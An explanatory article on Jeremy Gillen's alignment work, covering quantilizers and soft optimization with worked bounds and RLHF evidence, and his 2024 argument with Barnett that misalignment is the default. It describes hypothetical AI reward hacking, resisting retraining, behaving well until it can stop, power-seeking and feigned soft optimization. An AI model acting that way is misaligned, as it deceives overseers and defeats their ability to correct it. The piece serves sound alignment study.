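# Jeremy Gillen on soft optimization and why misalignment is the default

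## Who Jeremy Gillen is and how his view of alignment changed

Jeremy Gillen researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He publishes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much of the field's theoretical work first appears. In January 2023 he proposed that an AI should limit how hard it pursues a goal according to how reliably that goal has been described. He then changed his mind about how hard alignment is. A year after that proposal, he and Peter Barnett argued that if companies use current methods to build AI capable of large-scale new science, it will end up with goals nobody intended, and that catastrophe is then the default outcome.

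Gillen wrote the 2023 proposal *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* while in SERI MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. His mentor was John Wentworth, who works on mathematical theories of agency and abstraction. Gillen later worked on Vivek Hebbar's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has long specialized in the theory of alignment. By 2025 he described himself as an independent researcher working on ontology identification. This is the problem of making a goal about, say, people keep referring to people, even though the AI's model of the world may divide things up differently than its designers do and changes as the AI learns.

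### Goals, proxies and training

Suppose a bakery wants an AI that designs cakes people will enjoy eating. Enjoyment is slow and expensive to measure, so the bakery asks customers to rate photographs of cakes and builds the AI to get high ratings. Enjoyment is the goal, and the photograph rating is the proxy, the imperfect description of the goal that the AI optimizes.

Appearance works well enough as a proxy for taste among ordinary cakes, since a cake that looks fresh and well risen usually tastes good. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a proxy stops tracking the goal when someone optimizes it hard. An AI that searches through everything that could sit on a plate will eventually find that shaving foam holds its shape better than whipped cream and that varnish makes fruit shine.

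Each cake's rating is its true quality plus an error. Picking the top-rated cake selects partly for quality and partly for a large error in the cake's favor. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the top cake's lead in rating over a typical cake is error. If big errors are more common than equally big differences in quality, the share of error rises as more cakes are compared, until nearly the whole lead is error.

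Gillen is concerned with this far end, which he calls extremal Goodhart. He writes in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that choosing the plan with the highest expected score means searching for the one "with the most upward error in its value estimate." In the limit, the proxy becomes almost entirely uncorrelated with true value, and a very powerful AI would behave as if it were maximizing a randomly chosen goal.

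In the alignment field's best-known parable, people ask an AI for paperclips and it turns the world into paperclips. Gillen finds the story not very useful if the moral is that people asked for something dumb. He prefers to read it as showing that an AI that follows its instructions exactly needs extremely precise ones, because it will otherwise exploit any slight error in them. He thinks "tiny molecular squiggles" are a better image than paperclips, since the object that scores best under an imperfectly learned goal would probably be nothing a person recognizes.

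Baking also serves to separate outcomes from constraints. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, the January 2024 report, Gillen and Barnett contrast giving someone exact instructions for a cake with asking for a cake and leaving the steps to them. The second request is more outcome-oriented. They define a consequentialist goal as one whose success depends on actions only by way of the future state those actions bring about:

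P(success | actions, future state) = P(success | future state)

Whether an AI has achieved a consequentialist goal depends only on the future state, regardless of which actions led to it. (The word "consequentialist" implies no ethical theory here.) A constraint limits what the AI does along the way, so whether the AI complied depends only on its near-term actions and states. "Use only edible ingredients" is a constraint on the bakery's AI. Many tasks combine the two. In chess, for example, the goal is checkmate and the constraint is to make only legal moves.

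Constraints have their own version of Goodhart's law. Gillen and Barnett call a constraint shallow if it is easy to state but fails once something searches for a way around it. A ban on explicit falsehoods still permits selective disclosure and misleading definitions. In the bakery, the rule about edible ingredients rules out the shaving foam but allows a handsome cake made of dyed lard. They think deeper constraints, such as a rule against manipulating someone, tend to be most naturally stated as outcomes, in this case whether the conversation made the person's beliefs less true. That makes them harder to get around, but brings back the difficulty of describing an outcome correctly.

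Current methods do not even let the bakery install its chosen proxy in the AI, though the example has so far assumed that it can. Engineers run a model, give feedback on its output, adjust the model in response, and repeat. Gillen and Barnett call all such methods behavioral training. They include reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Next-token prediction, which trains a model to continue a text, also counts when the text describes goal-directed behavior.

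The feedback depends only on the output. After many rounds, the cake designer might be pursuing tasty cakes, high ratings, or the approval of whoever checks its work. Any of these goals could have produced the same cakes during training and earned the same feedback. They lead to different behavior later, for instance when the AI gets access to the ratings database.

Gillen and Barnett call an AI misaligned if the goals and constraints that describe its behavior well differ from the ones its creators intended. They are concerned with differences large enough to lead to bad outcomes. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. In his December 2025 essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen describes corrigibility as a workaround that reduces the danger of errors in an AI's goals, reasoning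 or beliefs. If the cake designer pursues ratings but is corrigible, the bakery can stop it after the first varnished strawberry and retrain it. If it is not corrigible, it has a reason to prevent the retraining, because its successor would earn lower ratings.

### The belief in safe simulators

When Gillen finished MATS, he was fairly hopeful because he saw language models as simulators. On this view, a model that has learned to predict text plays out whatever character or process the text calls for and has no goals of its own. Gillen described his old reasoning in a short note written some time after the 2024 report. He had thought that optimization by reinforcement learning is what makes a language model potentially dangerous, and that a model without it is just a simulator, which is safe. He had also thought that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would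 not move a model far from being a simulator, so researchers could turn language models into superhuman helpers with little risk. He had said so in a public presentation to people learning about alignment.

He now thinks this belief was wrong, and blames the "ambient memes of the time" and his own eagerness to update on whichever technology was performing best. He co-wrote the 2024 report partly as a reference on why the belief is wrong, but came to feel it tried to do too many other things.

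Gillen's main error was not asking what an AI must be like if it can do research. He had looked at the language models of the time, which were useful and had little in the way of goals, and inferred that useful systems would continue to be safe. He still thinks he was more or less right about those models, since a system without goals has no goals to be misaligned.

Gillen holds that some degree of goal-directedness has to appear somewhere between a text predictor and a researcher. A model trained on every cookbook can produce a recipe without being organized around getting a cake made. But if the oven fails, the eggs don't arrive and no cookbook covers the situation, a system needs some model of why certain actions lead to a cake, and it has to choose actions for that reason. He thinks research consists of such situations and that no other approach copes with new obstacles. When a critic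 replied that superhuman ability was beside the point if human-level AI could do the safety research, Gillen answered that the same argument applies at human-level generality.

His second error was to measure danger by the amount of reinforcement learning. This is a natural mistake, because reinforcement learning typically rewards goal-directed behavior, so across all AI systems one would expect more of it to go with more goal-directedness. But if research requires goal-directedness, every system that can do research has it, however they acquired it, and the amount of reinforcement learning no longer helps to tell those systems apart.

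This second correction holds only if the first does. If an AI could do serious research without being goal-directed, the amount of reinforcement learning would become informative again, and something like Gillen's old strategy would be worth considering. The correction also concerns only whether a system has goals, not what those goals are. Two equally capable systems with different training histories might well differ in how closely their goals match what their designers wanted. Gillen is pessimistic about that match because he thinks behavioral training in general only loosely controls a system's goals, and a lightly fine-tuned language model is also a product of behavioral training.

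He also stopped viewing language models as simulators, though he still sometimes finds the frame useful and sees some truth in it. A program that reproduced a person's thinking, including the underlying algorithm, would have that person's goals and would be aligned in that sense, but nobody is trying to build one. Such a program would have to generalize far beyond its training data to remain a faithful copy as it learned new things and reflected on itself. Gillen expects that developers who aimed for this would have to give up a great deal of competence.

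One reader who agreed with Gillen offered a test case against the view that language models are simulators. A hash function scrambles text in a way that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose the training data contain many strings scrambled by a weak hash, each followed by its original. Whoever made the data scrambled the originals first, then placed each scrambled string before its original. A model that predicts such data well has to unscramble the strings, which nobody did to produce the data, so it cannot merely be replaying the process behind the text. Another reader objected that a current model would fail to learn this with a strong hash and would fall back on imitation. He proposed varying the strength of the hash to measure which description fits better, and asked how, without such experiments, the first reader had come to believe that language models are predictors. He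 added that he was arguing more against the predictor view than for the simulator view, and the two did not reach agreement.

The hash example shows that a predictor can acquire skills that the people who wrote its training text never used, so the model may not share the familiar limits of human writers. To show that the model has goals, Gillen also needs the argument from research ability, and most of the later disagreement with him is about that argument.

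The reader with the hash example also said the main protection at the time was that developers trained models on single short predictions, so the models had little direct practice at long chains of thought. That protection was already weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

### Which works represent his present view

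Gillen warns on his profile that most of his writing before mid-2023 is "not representative of my current views about alignment difficulty." His work since the change effectively begins with the January 2024 report, which gives his and Barnett's views, not MIRI's. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, which he co-wrote, followed in November 2024, and *Detect Goodhart and shut down* in January 2025. In the December 2025 essay, he stated his pessimism about as strongly as he ever has. He concluded that developers who rely on testing an AI and patching the faults they find are "near guaranteed to fail," meaning that the corrigibility they aim for will not survive the change from test conditions to real use.

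About ten posts from 2022 and the first days of 2023 fall on the other side of the line. They start with *Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams* in April 2022, continue with mostly co-written posts that summer and autumn, including *Finding Goals in the World Model* and *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, and end with the soft optimization proposal of 2 January 2023. The *AISC team report* describes work on soft optimization that Gillen and a team did at the 2023 AI Safety Camp. It came out on 27 June, almost exactly on the line, but it covers research from the preceding months, so it is safer to group it with the older posts.

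The warning concerns the difficulty of the problem, not the mathematics of the 2023 proposal. The proposal derives a limit on how hard an AI should optimize from a measure of how reliable its proxy is. That derivation is as sound as its assumptions, regardless of what Gillen now thinks of the odds. The title of his January 2025 post shows that he is still interested in the problem.

His plan for using soft optimization has held up much less well. In 2023 he wanted an agent that would help solve alignment properly while staying "safely bounded" and focused on fairly simple tasks, and he noted that fine-tuned language models already behave much like soft optimizers. In the comments he added that he expected people to need help from the first generally capable AI, working as a soft optimizer, to find a more permanent solution. A year later he and Barnett wrote in *Without fundamental advances,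 misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that they did not expect AI-assisted research to be both safe and much faster than existing research.

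## Soft optimization: how hard should an AI pursue a goal that may be wrong?

Gillen's 2023 proposal builds on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed at MIRI in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ that represents ordinary behavior, such as the plans a person could come up with, weighted by how likely a person is to carry them out. It ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under γ. At q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer, which always picks the plan with the top score.

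Picking at random limits how much more often any one plan can come up. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer drops 90% of the base distribution and multiplies the probability of the rest by ten. If bakers varnish their strawberries in one cake out of a million, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their cakes does so at most once in 100,000, however well varnish photographs. A maximizer might do it every time. The same reasoning covers any harm that the proxy leaves out. If c(π) is the cost of plan π, and is never negative, then

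E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c]

Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing plans gets a higher expected score while keeping this guarantee for every possible cost function. An agent that keeps the guarantee can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. It gets the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring plans to that limit and never choosing the others.

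The guarantee is only relative, and MIRI cautioned in *New paper* (2015) that the design depends strongly on the choice of γ. Taylor worried that many ordinary actions have very good and very bad side effects that roughly cancel out, and that a quantilizer might multiply the harms by 1/q while losing the benefits that offset them. Ryan Carey concluded in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result if the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey thought only imitation was safe in theory for fully general tasks, where the unforeseen effects could be enormously good or bad.

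### Deriving q from the error in the proxy

Gillen objected that under the cost guarantee designers have to guess q, because nobody knows the cost function or how much cost would be too much. He proposed that they instead measure how reliable the proxy is on ordinary plans, then choose the q with the highest guaranteed true value given that measurement.

Taylor had already published a simpler version of this idea in January 2016. Gillen found it a few days before posting his own version and was "a bit disappointed", since he had thought the idea was completely new. Taylor assumed that the proxy's average error over γ is at most k. A quantilizer may keep exactly the plans where the errors are, so its average error can be as high as k/q.

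As an illustration, suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 - q/2. In the worst case all the error consists of overestimates within that fraction, and the guaranteed true value is 1 - q/2 - k/q. For k = 0.02 this gives:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
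| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | none |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), which is 0.2 here. At q = 0.01, every plan the quantilizer keeps could be worthless, and that would use only about half of the permitted error. A better proxy justifies harder optimization. If it lowers k to 0.005, the best q falls to 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 0.9.

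In this example, a more accurate proxy justifies harder optimization only slowly, since the proxy must become four times as accurate to halve the best q. Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, though he warns against trusting the comparison too far. For 0.001 to be the best q, the proxy's average error would have to be one part in two million. Other distributions of scores would give other figures, but Gillen acknowledges that his method generally needs very high certainty about values before it allows much optimization.

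### Gillen's version

Taylor's bound treats the proxy as a single score for each plan. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen uses a proxy that also represents how uncertain each score is. He assumes a true utility function V_true, which gives each plan π a value between 0 and 1. The AI does not know this function, but it has a fixed probability distribution φ over possible utility functions, perhaps learned from examples of people performing tasks. For any plan π, φ(v | π) is the probability density that φ gives to the value v. This density might be narrow for a plan to bake a sponge cake and wide for a plan to bake something no baker has made.

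The designers then need a bound B on φ's average log loss over ordinary plans:

E_γ[-log φ(V_true(π) | π)] ≤ B

The loss is large when φ gave the true value a low density. Designers can estimate the loss on rated examples kept out of training, then use standard statistical inequalities to turn the estimate into an upper bound that holds with high probability.

Next, Gillen writes the AI's own distribution over plans, p, as a reweighting of γ. Each plan's probability is proportional to γ(π)L(π), for some non-negative weight L(π), and he generalizes q to

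q = E_γ[L] / max L

A quantilizer has L = 1 for the plans it keeps and L = 0 for the others, so its q is the same as before. Taylor's inequality still holds: the average of any non-negative cost under p is at most 1/q times its average under γ.

Log loss can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1, so Gillen adds a constant C before applying the inequality. The post has the sign of C reversed. It defines C as the lowest possible loss, and adding a negative number to a negative loss makes it more negative. If φ's highest density is 5, the lowest loss is -log 5, or about -1.61, and C has to be +1.61. This looks like a slip of notation, because Gillen later describes the step as adding the modal log density, which has the right sign. With C as the logarithm of φ's highest density, the result is

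E_p[-log φ(V_true(π) | π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q

Let G(p) be the set of all utility functions that would satisfy this inequality in place of V_true. The designers can't rule out any of them, so Gillen has the AI choose the distribution with the best worst case:

p* = argmax_p min_{V in G(p)} E_p[V(π)]

As p concentrates on fewer plans, q falls, the right-hand side of the inequality grows, and G(p) includes worse utility functions. At some point this outweighs the benefit of the higher scores. Gillen tried the method on a toy problem with 40 plans. The best q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the proxy improved.

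With Taylor's bound, the best policy is always a quantilizer, but with Gillen's it sometimes cuts off the very top of the ranking as well. Where φ is wide, a low true value would be unsurprising, so the worst case can include one while adding little log loss. The varnished strawberry may have the highest expected score of any dessert and still be dropped because its value is so uncertain. A commenter argued that the optimal policy must always be a rescaled portion of the base distribution. Gillen agreed, and described it as quantilizing by the lowest value the bound allows.

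The post's title is about how precisely people have to describe what they want. For a maximizer, the target is very small. If the AI stops at a suitable q, a rougher description is good enough. That description may cover only a single task and leave the AI uncertain about everything else. Gillen thinks AI can learn this uncertainty more easily than values, because a simple rule, such as being less certain further from the training data, might work.

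Gillen hoped to get a bounded assistant for alignment research this way. Its developers would show it good and bad attempts at a task, such as running an experiment, and rate the outcomes. The assistant would then avoid outcomes unlike any it had seen, so nobody would have to list every possible disaster in advance. But people can only rate outcomes they can evaluate, and the bound is almost useless in situations absent from the training data. Gillen also noted that a model trained to optimize softly might only pretend to while optimizing harder.

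### Objections and replies

One commenter observed that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is the best solution to some worst-case problem. For example, developers of language models commonly penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and this penalty is optimal against a certain set of errors in the reward. The commenter concluded that capping optimization is a common idea and that the interesting question is which worst-case problem people want to solve. Gillen agreed, and thought the new part was showing that people want to avoid selecting for overestimates and can do so with a bound they measure instead of a number they guess.

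Another reader said the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it. Gillen conceded that the method still slightly favors plans whose value is overestimated, but he expected the damage to stay constant as better proxies permit harder optimization. In the worked example the damage shrinks, with the largest possible average error at the best q falling from 0.1 when k = 0.02 to 0.05 when k = 0.005.

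The same reader expected people to be constantly tempted to let the AI optimize a little harder, since each increase would do little harm until it was too late. Gillen also agreed with this, but he hoped people would be less inclined to tamper with a calculated q than with one somebody picked by hand. This is a weak safeguard because the calculation assumes the worst case, so the AI will usually do better than its guarantee, and a company that raises the limit slightly will usually like the results.

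Actions that are each fairly ordinary can add up to a very unusual plan. Taylor showed that if an AI quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 1/8, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely, while quantilizing the pair as a whole keeps the limit at 8. Over ten separate decisions, the limit is about a billion. In another of her examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute. Each trade is a coin flip under γ, but a million trades could spell out the source code of a dangerous program, which another computer happens to record and run.

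Gillen's solution is to define the distribution over whole plans first, and then draw each action given the ones before it. A commenter doubted this would work, because plans rarely break up exactly into such steps. In principle the split always exists, but computing it exactly requires knowing how good every continuation would be. Gillen hoped an approximate split would be enough, with the AI discarding some of the plans it draws so that the rest occur in the right proportions. He had not yet worked on this.

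A quantilizer might also build a maximizer, or turn itself into one, because that is a very effective way to get a high score. In MIRI's view, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unusual under γ. This protection is weaker if γ describes people whose job is writing optimization software. Gillen accepted that quantilizers are not always reflectively stable, meaning they might not keep their own restraint if they could modify themselves or build a successor. His best guess at a fix was to add a penalty, devised by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, on plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter replied that quantilizers can be reflectively stable and pointed to forthcoming work by Alex Appel.

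Turner had doubts about quantilizers. Using the example of an AI meant to make diamonds, he and Garrett Baker asked where the base distribution and the threshold come from, and whether any threshold would yield plans that mostly produce real diamonds. Gillen answered that the base distribution is an imitation of people and that uncertainty about the utility function sets the threshold. He said such a threshold exists if knowledge of the utility function is good enough, but granted that with a uniform distribution over all possible plans, the bound would have to be extremely tight.

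Gillen had also written that any useful agent must in effect optimize against some internal grader. Turner replied that Gillen had misread the criticism, which is aimed at agents whose ultimate goal is a high evaluation, and Gillen withdrew the paragraph. For example, someone looking for the most fun-seeming plan for a free afternoon would choose one that merely tricks them into expecting fun, while someone planning to have fun would not. Gillen's answers address how hard an agent should optimize for a high evaluation, but not how to build an agent that cares about the outcome being evaluated.

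### What the AI Safety Camp team found

Gillen had some reservations about assuming the worst about the proxy's errors. In a later comment, he noted that designers who know how the errors are distributed can calculate which percentile of plan is best and take it without any randomness. He and four colleagues explored this case at the 2023 AI Safety Camp. The *AISC team report* opens with an argument against soft optimization, which is that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function should maximize expected utility. Such an agent already discounts each high score by the error it expects, so on average it gets the utility it predicted.

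The team worked out how expected true value changes with the proxy score in several toy examples. With one family of bell-shaped curves, true value kept rising with the score unless the errors' tails were both heavier than the true values' tails and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values fairly often. When the size of the error varied between plans, the best plans had modest scores, and plans with very high scores were worth no more than an average plan. Mixing several sources of error made the expected value rise and fall at intermediate scores as well, a pattern the team called "Goodhart's rollercoaster".

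A real agent has only an estimate of the right beliefs. If it maximizes expected value under that estimate, it is optimizing a proxy again, and this was enough to bring back Goodhart's law in the team's simulation. Its beliefs about the errors in that estimate would have the same problem. This is a good reason to want some restraint in addition to careful reasoning about uncertainty, but it doesn't favor quantilizers over other kinds of restraint. The team was still working on empirical tests of soft optimization when the report came out.

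### Does staying close to a base model work?

Much of the relevant evidence since then comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model (the proxy) on people's ratings and then train an AI to score well on it. Gillen had pointed out that a standard training objective, the average of log L minus the KL divergence from γ, produces the soft optimizer with weights L. RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β has the same form, with L = exp(R/β) for an output with reward R.

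RLHF therefore has a q in Gillen's sense. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, q is at least exp(-R_max/β). If rewards have no upper limit, q is zero, so Taylor's inequality gives no guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence, yet are no more useful than it. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output whose reward is far too high. A quantilizer with a fixed q can't do this, because it can make those outputs at most 1/q times as likely as they are under the base model.

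The same paper covers quantilizers, which it calls conditioning on high reward. As q goes to zero, the quantilizer's plans become no better on average than ordinary ones if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent, true value can grow without limit, and a worst-case rule like Gillen's would give up most of that value. So the right amount of optimization depends on the errors, as Gillen holds, but their average size is not enough to determine it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They warn that in practice errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

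A low measured error does not protect against a bad policy if the AI then optimizes without a cap. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed that a reward model can be accurate on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimization shifts the AI toward situations that were rare in the data. A low enough error does guarantee a good policy, but no single threshold works for all data distributions. This supports Gillen's decision to tie q to the error.

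Experiments with image generators and language models partly fit his picture. *GARDO* (2025) considers two images that are equally likely under the reference model and shows that if the proxy scores the worse one higher by 2β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, the trained model produces it about seven times as often as the better one. The penalty does not distinguish reliable high scores from unreliable ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts reward where the reward model is uncertain, much as Gillen's method cuts off the noisy top of the ranking. The paper uses this to explain why a related penalty reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward.

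One result fits Gillen's calculation less well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in which the developers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. In theory, n such stages should end at the same policy as one stage with a penalty n times weaker. The proxy reward was about what the theory predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher. How a model reaches its final policy evidently matters too, and Gillen's calculation considers only the final policy.

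The choice of base distribution also limits what soft optimization can achieve. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that tying an image model too tightly to a weak reference model can lower its quality, and used a stronger reference. A more worrying problem is that developers don't have the actual distribution of human behavior, only a model that imitates it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that staying close to such an imitation is not a reliable way to control a capable agent. An imitator that can't confidently predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to many actions, including ones no person would take. Gillen's base distribution is a human imitator, so his inequality would still hold only if the designers measured the proxy's error on the imitator's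 plans, including the strange ones, and not just on the plans of the people it imitates.

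## The 2024 argument that misalignment is the default, and the replies to it

Soft optimization is only useful if designers can decide what an AI optimizes and how hard. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett argue that current methods don't give designers that control over an AI capable of large-scale science. They argue that such an AI must choose actions for their consequences and keep learning after training. They also argue that training only loosely constrains its goals, and that the wrong goals would lead to catastrophe. Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so they ask readers who reject one to treat the rest as conditional on it. They are fairly confident about most of the individual claims, but they think the report probably contains mistakes, one of which could plausibly change the conclusion dramatically.

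Gillen and Barnett argue that behavioral training is unlikely to produce a safe AI scientist, not that one is impossible. They also think an AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent.

### Does research require an AI that plans?

Gillen and Barnett are writing about tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call a task hard if very few possible courses of action succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps to it, and the obstacles are new and varied. For example, nobody today can list the steps to a cancer cure, but people can easily say that the treatment should remove the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed.

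Storing the desired outcome and working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less computation and is more reliable than storing a response to every obstacle in advance. An AI could in principle do the latter, but it would need a huge amount of computation and would still fail at the first truly new kind of obstacle. Gillen and Barnett conclude that an AI capable of hard tasks will behave roughly as if it has consequentialist goals. Its behavior need not fit this description perfectly, since people often give up on things and are still consequentialist enough to have reshaped the world.

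A commenter named Simon objected that science may be more like chess. A chess program searches hard for winning moves but does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, because it optimizes only within the game. Developers could likewise reward an AI for theories and designs that are good by some scientific standard, without regard to what happens once people use them. Simon thought training would then produce an AI that ignores the actual future, because ignoring it is the simpler way to solve the problem. He granted that a fully automated scientist that also ran the experiments would be dangerous.

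Gillen replied that a fusion rocket design is good only if the rocket works when someone builds it. A designer has to consider, for example, whether manufacturing will leave the metal weak. He accepted chess and formal theorem proving as exceptions, because people can write down exactly what counts as a solution without mentioning the future. He also saw a possible loophole, in which the AI designs rockets for an imaginary world that resembles the real one, but he didn't see why this would be simpler to learn in training. Simon's proposal is most plausible for an assistant that only thinks up theories. For engineering, the imaginary world has to be realistic enough to make the designs work, and Simon himself warned that a very detailed simulation could become risky.

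Matt MacDermott raised a different doubt in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, his unfinished 2024 dialogue with Gillen. He agreed that an AI able to complete a six-month machine learning project must be able to plan, but thought it might consider only the usual research methods when planning. It could know how to hack into a server to get more computer chips and never consider doing so. MacDermott thought how much an AI knows is probably separate from how much of that knowledge it uses in planning. A model trained on human research might become very good at combining the tactics it had seen, without searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal.

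Gillen answered that researchers constantly notice that they lack something, look for it, and use what they find. An AI that has practiced this in thousands of situations would do the same when it runs short of chips. He claimed that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that are less like the AI's training data than the plan to get the chips is. MacDermott said he had no refutation and needed to think about it. Neither had a precise measure of how different two tasks are, and Gillen's claim depends on one that matches how AI systems generalize.

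MacDermott imagined training a model to answer "blah" whenever "blah" appeared in the prompt, and argued that it would learn a simple rule for those prompts instead of planning how to say "blah". Gillen came to accept this smaller point for a single word. He also agreed that training can instill habits that affect behavior without being goals, such as a preference for one scientist's style of research. But he expected such habits to give way on long projects, because an AI that noticed it rarely had certain kinds of ideas would look for ways to have more of them.

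This is also why Gillen thinks goals that depend on context are unstable. In the note that led to the dialogue, Gillen described a person who drops everything whenever there is ice cream around. That person is worse at everything else and will try to fix the habit. Similarly, someone who refuses free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday. Gillen admitted that the pressure to fix such inconsistencies varies in strength and that he didn't know how hard they are to remove. A rule against taking other people's chips might hinder an AI very little on most projects, which would leave it little reason to get rid of the rule.

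The dialogue stopped before they had properly discussed reflection, meaning an AI's examination of its own habits and goals. Gillen guessed that MacDermott would train the AI not to reflect, with a small loss of ability. A reader proposed a similar AI, which could rethink its approach to a problem but never its highest-level aims. Gillen doubted that such a restriction could last through six months of work on a nearly impossible problem while it was getting in the way of the solution.

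### An AI that keeps learning

Scientists also have to learn things that nobody knew when their project began. Manhattan Project researchers, for example, invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI doing comparable work must largely direct its own learning. A person who chose every lesson would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and the project would go little faster than human research. If the person just approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is in effect directing its own learning.

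They illustrate this with an assistant that does four hours of human work almost instantly and then reports back. Suppose a researcher has a 12-hour day and wants to work 30 times as fast. The assistant has to produce 360 hours of work a day, or 90 four-hour tasks, which leaves the researcher eight minutes to read each result and set the next task.

Wiping the assistant's memory after each task would seem to keep it from planning far ahead, but also from doing useful work on a large project. A scientist who joined the Manhattan Project with no memory of it could not catch up and contribute anything within four hours. If the assistant keeps its memory, it can build up skills and plans over months, so the four-hour limit is no longer a good guide to what it can do.

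The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. At three times normal speed, the same researcher would set nine tasks a day and have 80 minutes for each, which is enough for some real checking. The example is therefore an argument against very fast research under close human direction, but not against more modest assistance.

One critic thought that even very fast research could be manageable. Research programs built on language models at the time took their instructions from prompts that anyone could read, and he expected that people would mostly review the results. He cited a forecast that by 2030 a developer could run enough copies of a model to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Gillen replied that if the copies can direct research themselves, they form a small civilization of agents with goals of their own, and somebody has to persuade them to work on other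 people's problems. If they can't direct research, the few people who can become the bottleneck. Gillen said he might change his mind if AI stayed at exactly the level of a human researcher for more than two years, giving people time to experiment, but he expected developers to make it smarter instead.

### What training leaves open

The core of the argument is that many different goals can earn the same feedback in training, as with the cake designer. Gillen and Barnett describe several ways an AI could do well in training and later pursue something its designers never intended.

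An AI can avoid bad behavior because of a false belief. Suppose developers train an AI on puzzles, and it finds a way to hack the program that checks its solutions. They catch it and give it a low reward. The AI might learn not to want to cheat, or it might learn that hacking the checker doesn't work. Its behavior in training is the same in both cases. But if it learned only that the hack doesn't work, it has no reason to avoid the hack once it discovers that it does.

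A constraint can also be separate from the goal. Gillen and Barnett imagine a chess program trained to keep its bishops as far apart as possible. The program still aims to win, but it learns the constraint as a rule of thumb that steers its search away from certain positions. When it searches more deeply, it finds that breaking the rule wins more games, and the search overrides the rule. Similarly, a person with a fear of heights may work to overcome it if it gets in the way of something important.

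An AI's goals can drift. For example, an AI might take its goal from a written description at the start of each puzzle. This works well while the puzzles are short, but months into a research project, the AI could read a passage that resembles such a description and adopt a new goal by mistake. One reader added that an AI that values warmth might learn that warmth is just the motion of particles, conclude that warmth doesn't exist, and stop caring about it.

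An AI can come to want something for its own sake that was at first only useful for its task. For example, an AI that runs a factory will often benefit from more influence over the employees, so training may reward a desire for influence along with a desire to run the factory well. The desire for influence might not matter until the AI has a chance to gain far more power over people than the factory needs.

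Finally, an AI that understands its training might behave well until it can safely stop, to keep its developers from changing its goals. Gillen and Barnett think this could happen alongside the other failures, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because any single failure is enough to leave the AI misaligned.

A commenter who had skimmed the report found this part speculative and saw no reason for constraints to form a separate shell around a goal. Gillen was surprised by this. He saw the examples as ways that training fails to determine how an AI works, and said that outer constraints are very common. His examples were the habits and addictions that people don't endorse, and the urge to breathe that they feel while trying to hold their breath.

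His reply supports the claim that training leaves many possibilities open, but it doesn't show how likely the bad ones are. Training methods favor some solutions over others, and if they happen to favor the intended goal, the number of alternatives matters much less. Gillen and Barnett acknowledge in a footnote that goals that are simple for the training algorithm are more likely to be learned correctly. Their pessimism therefore depends partly on the view that what people want from a powerful AI is complicated for the training algorithm.

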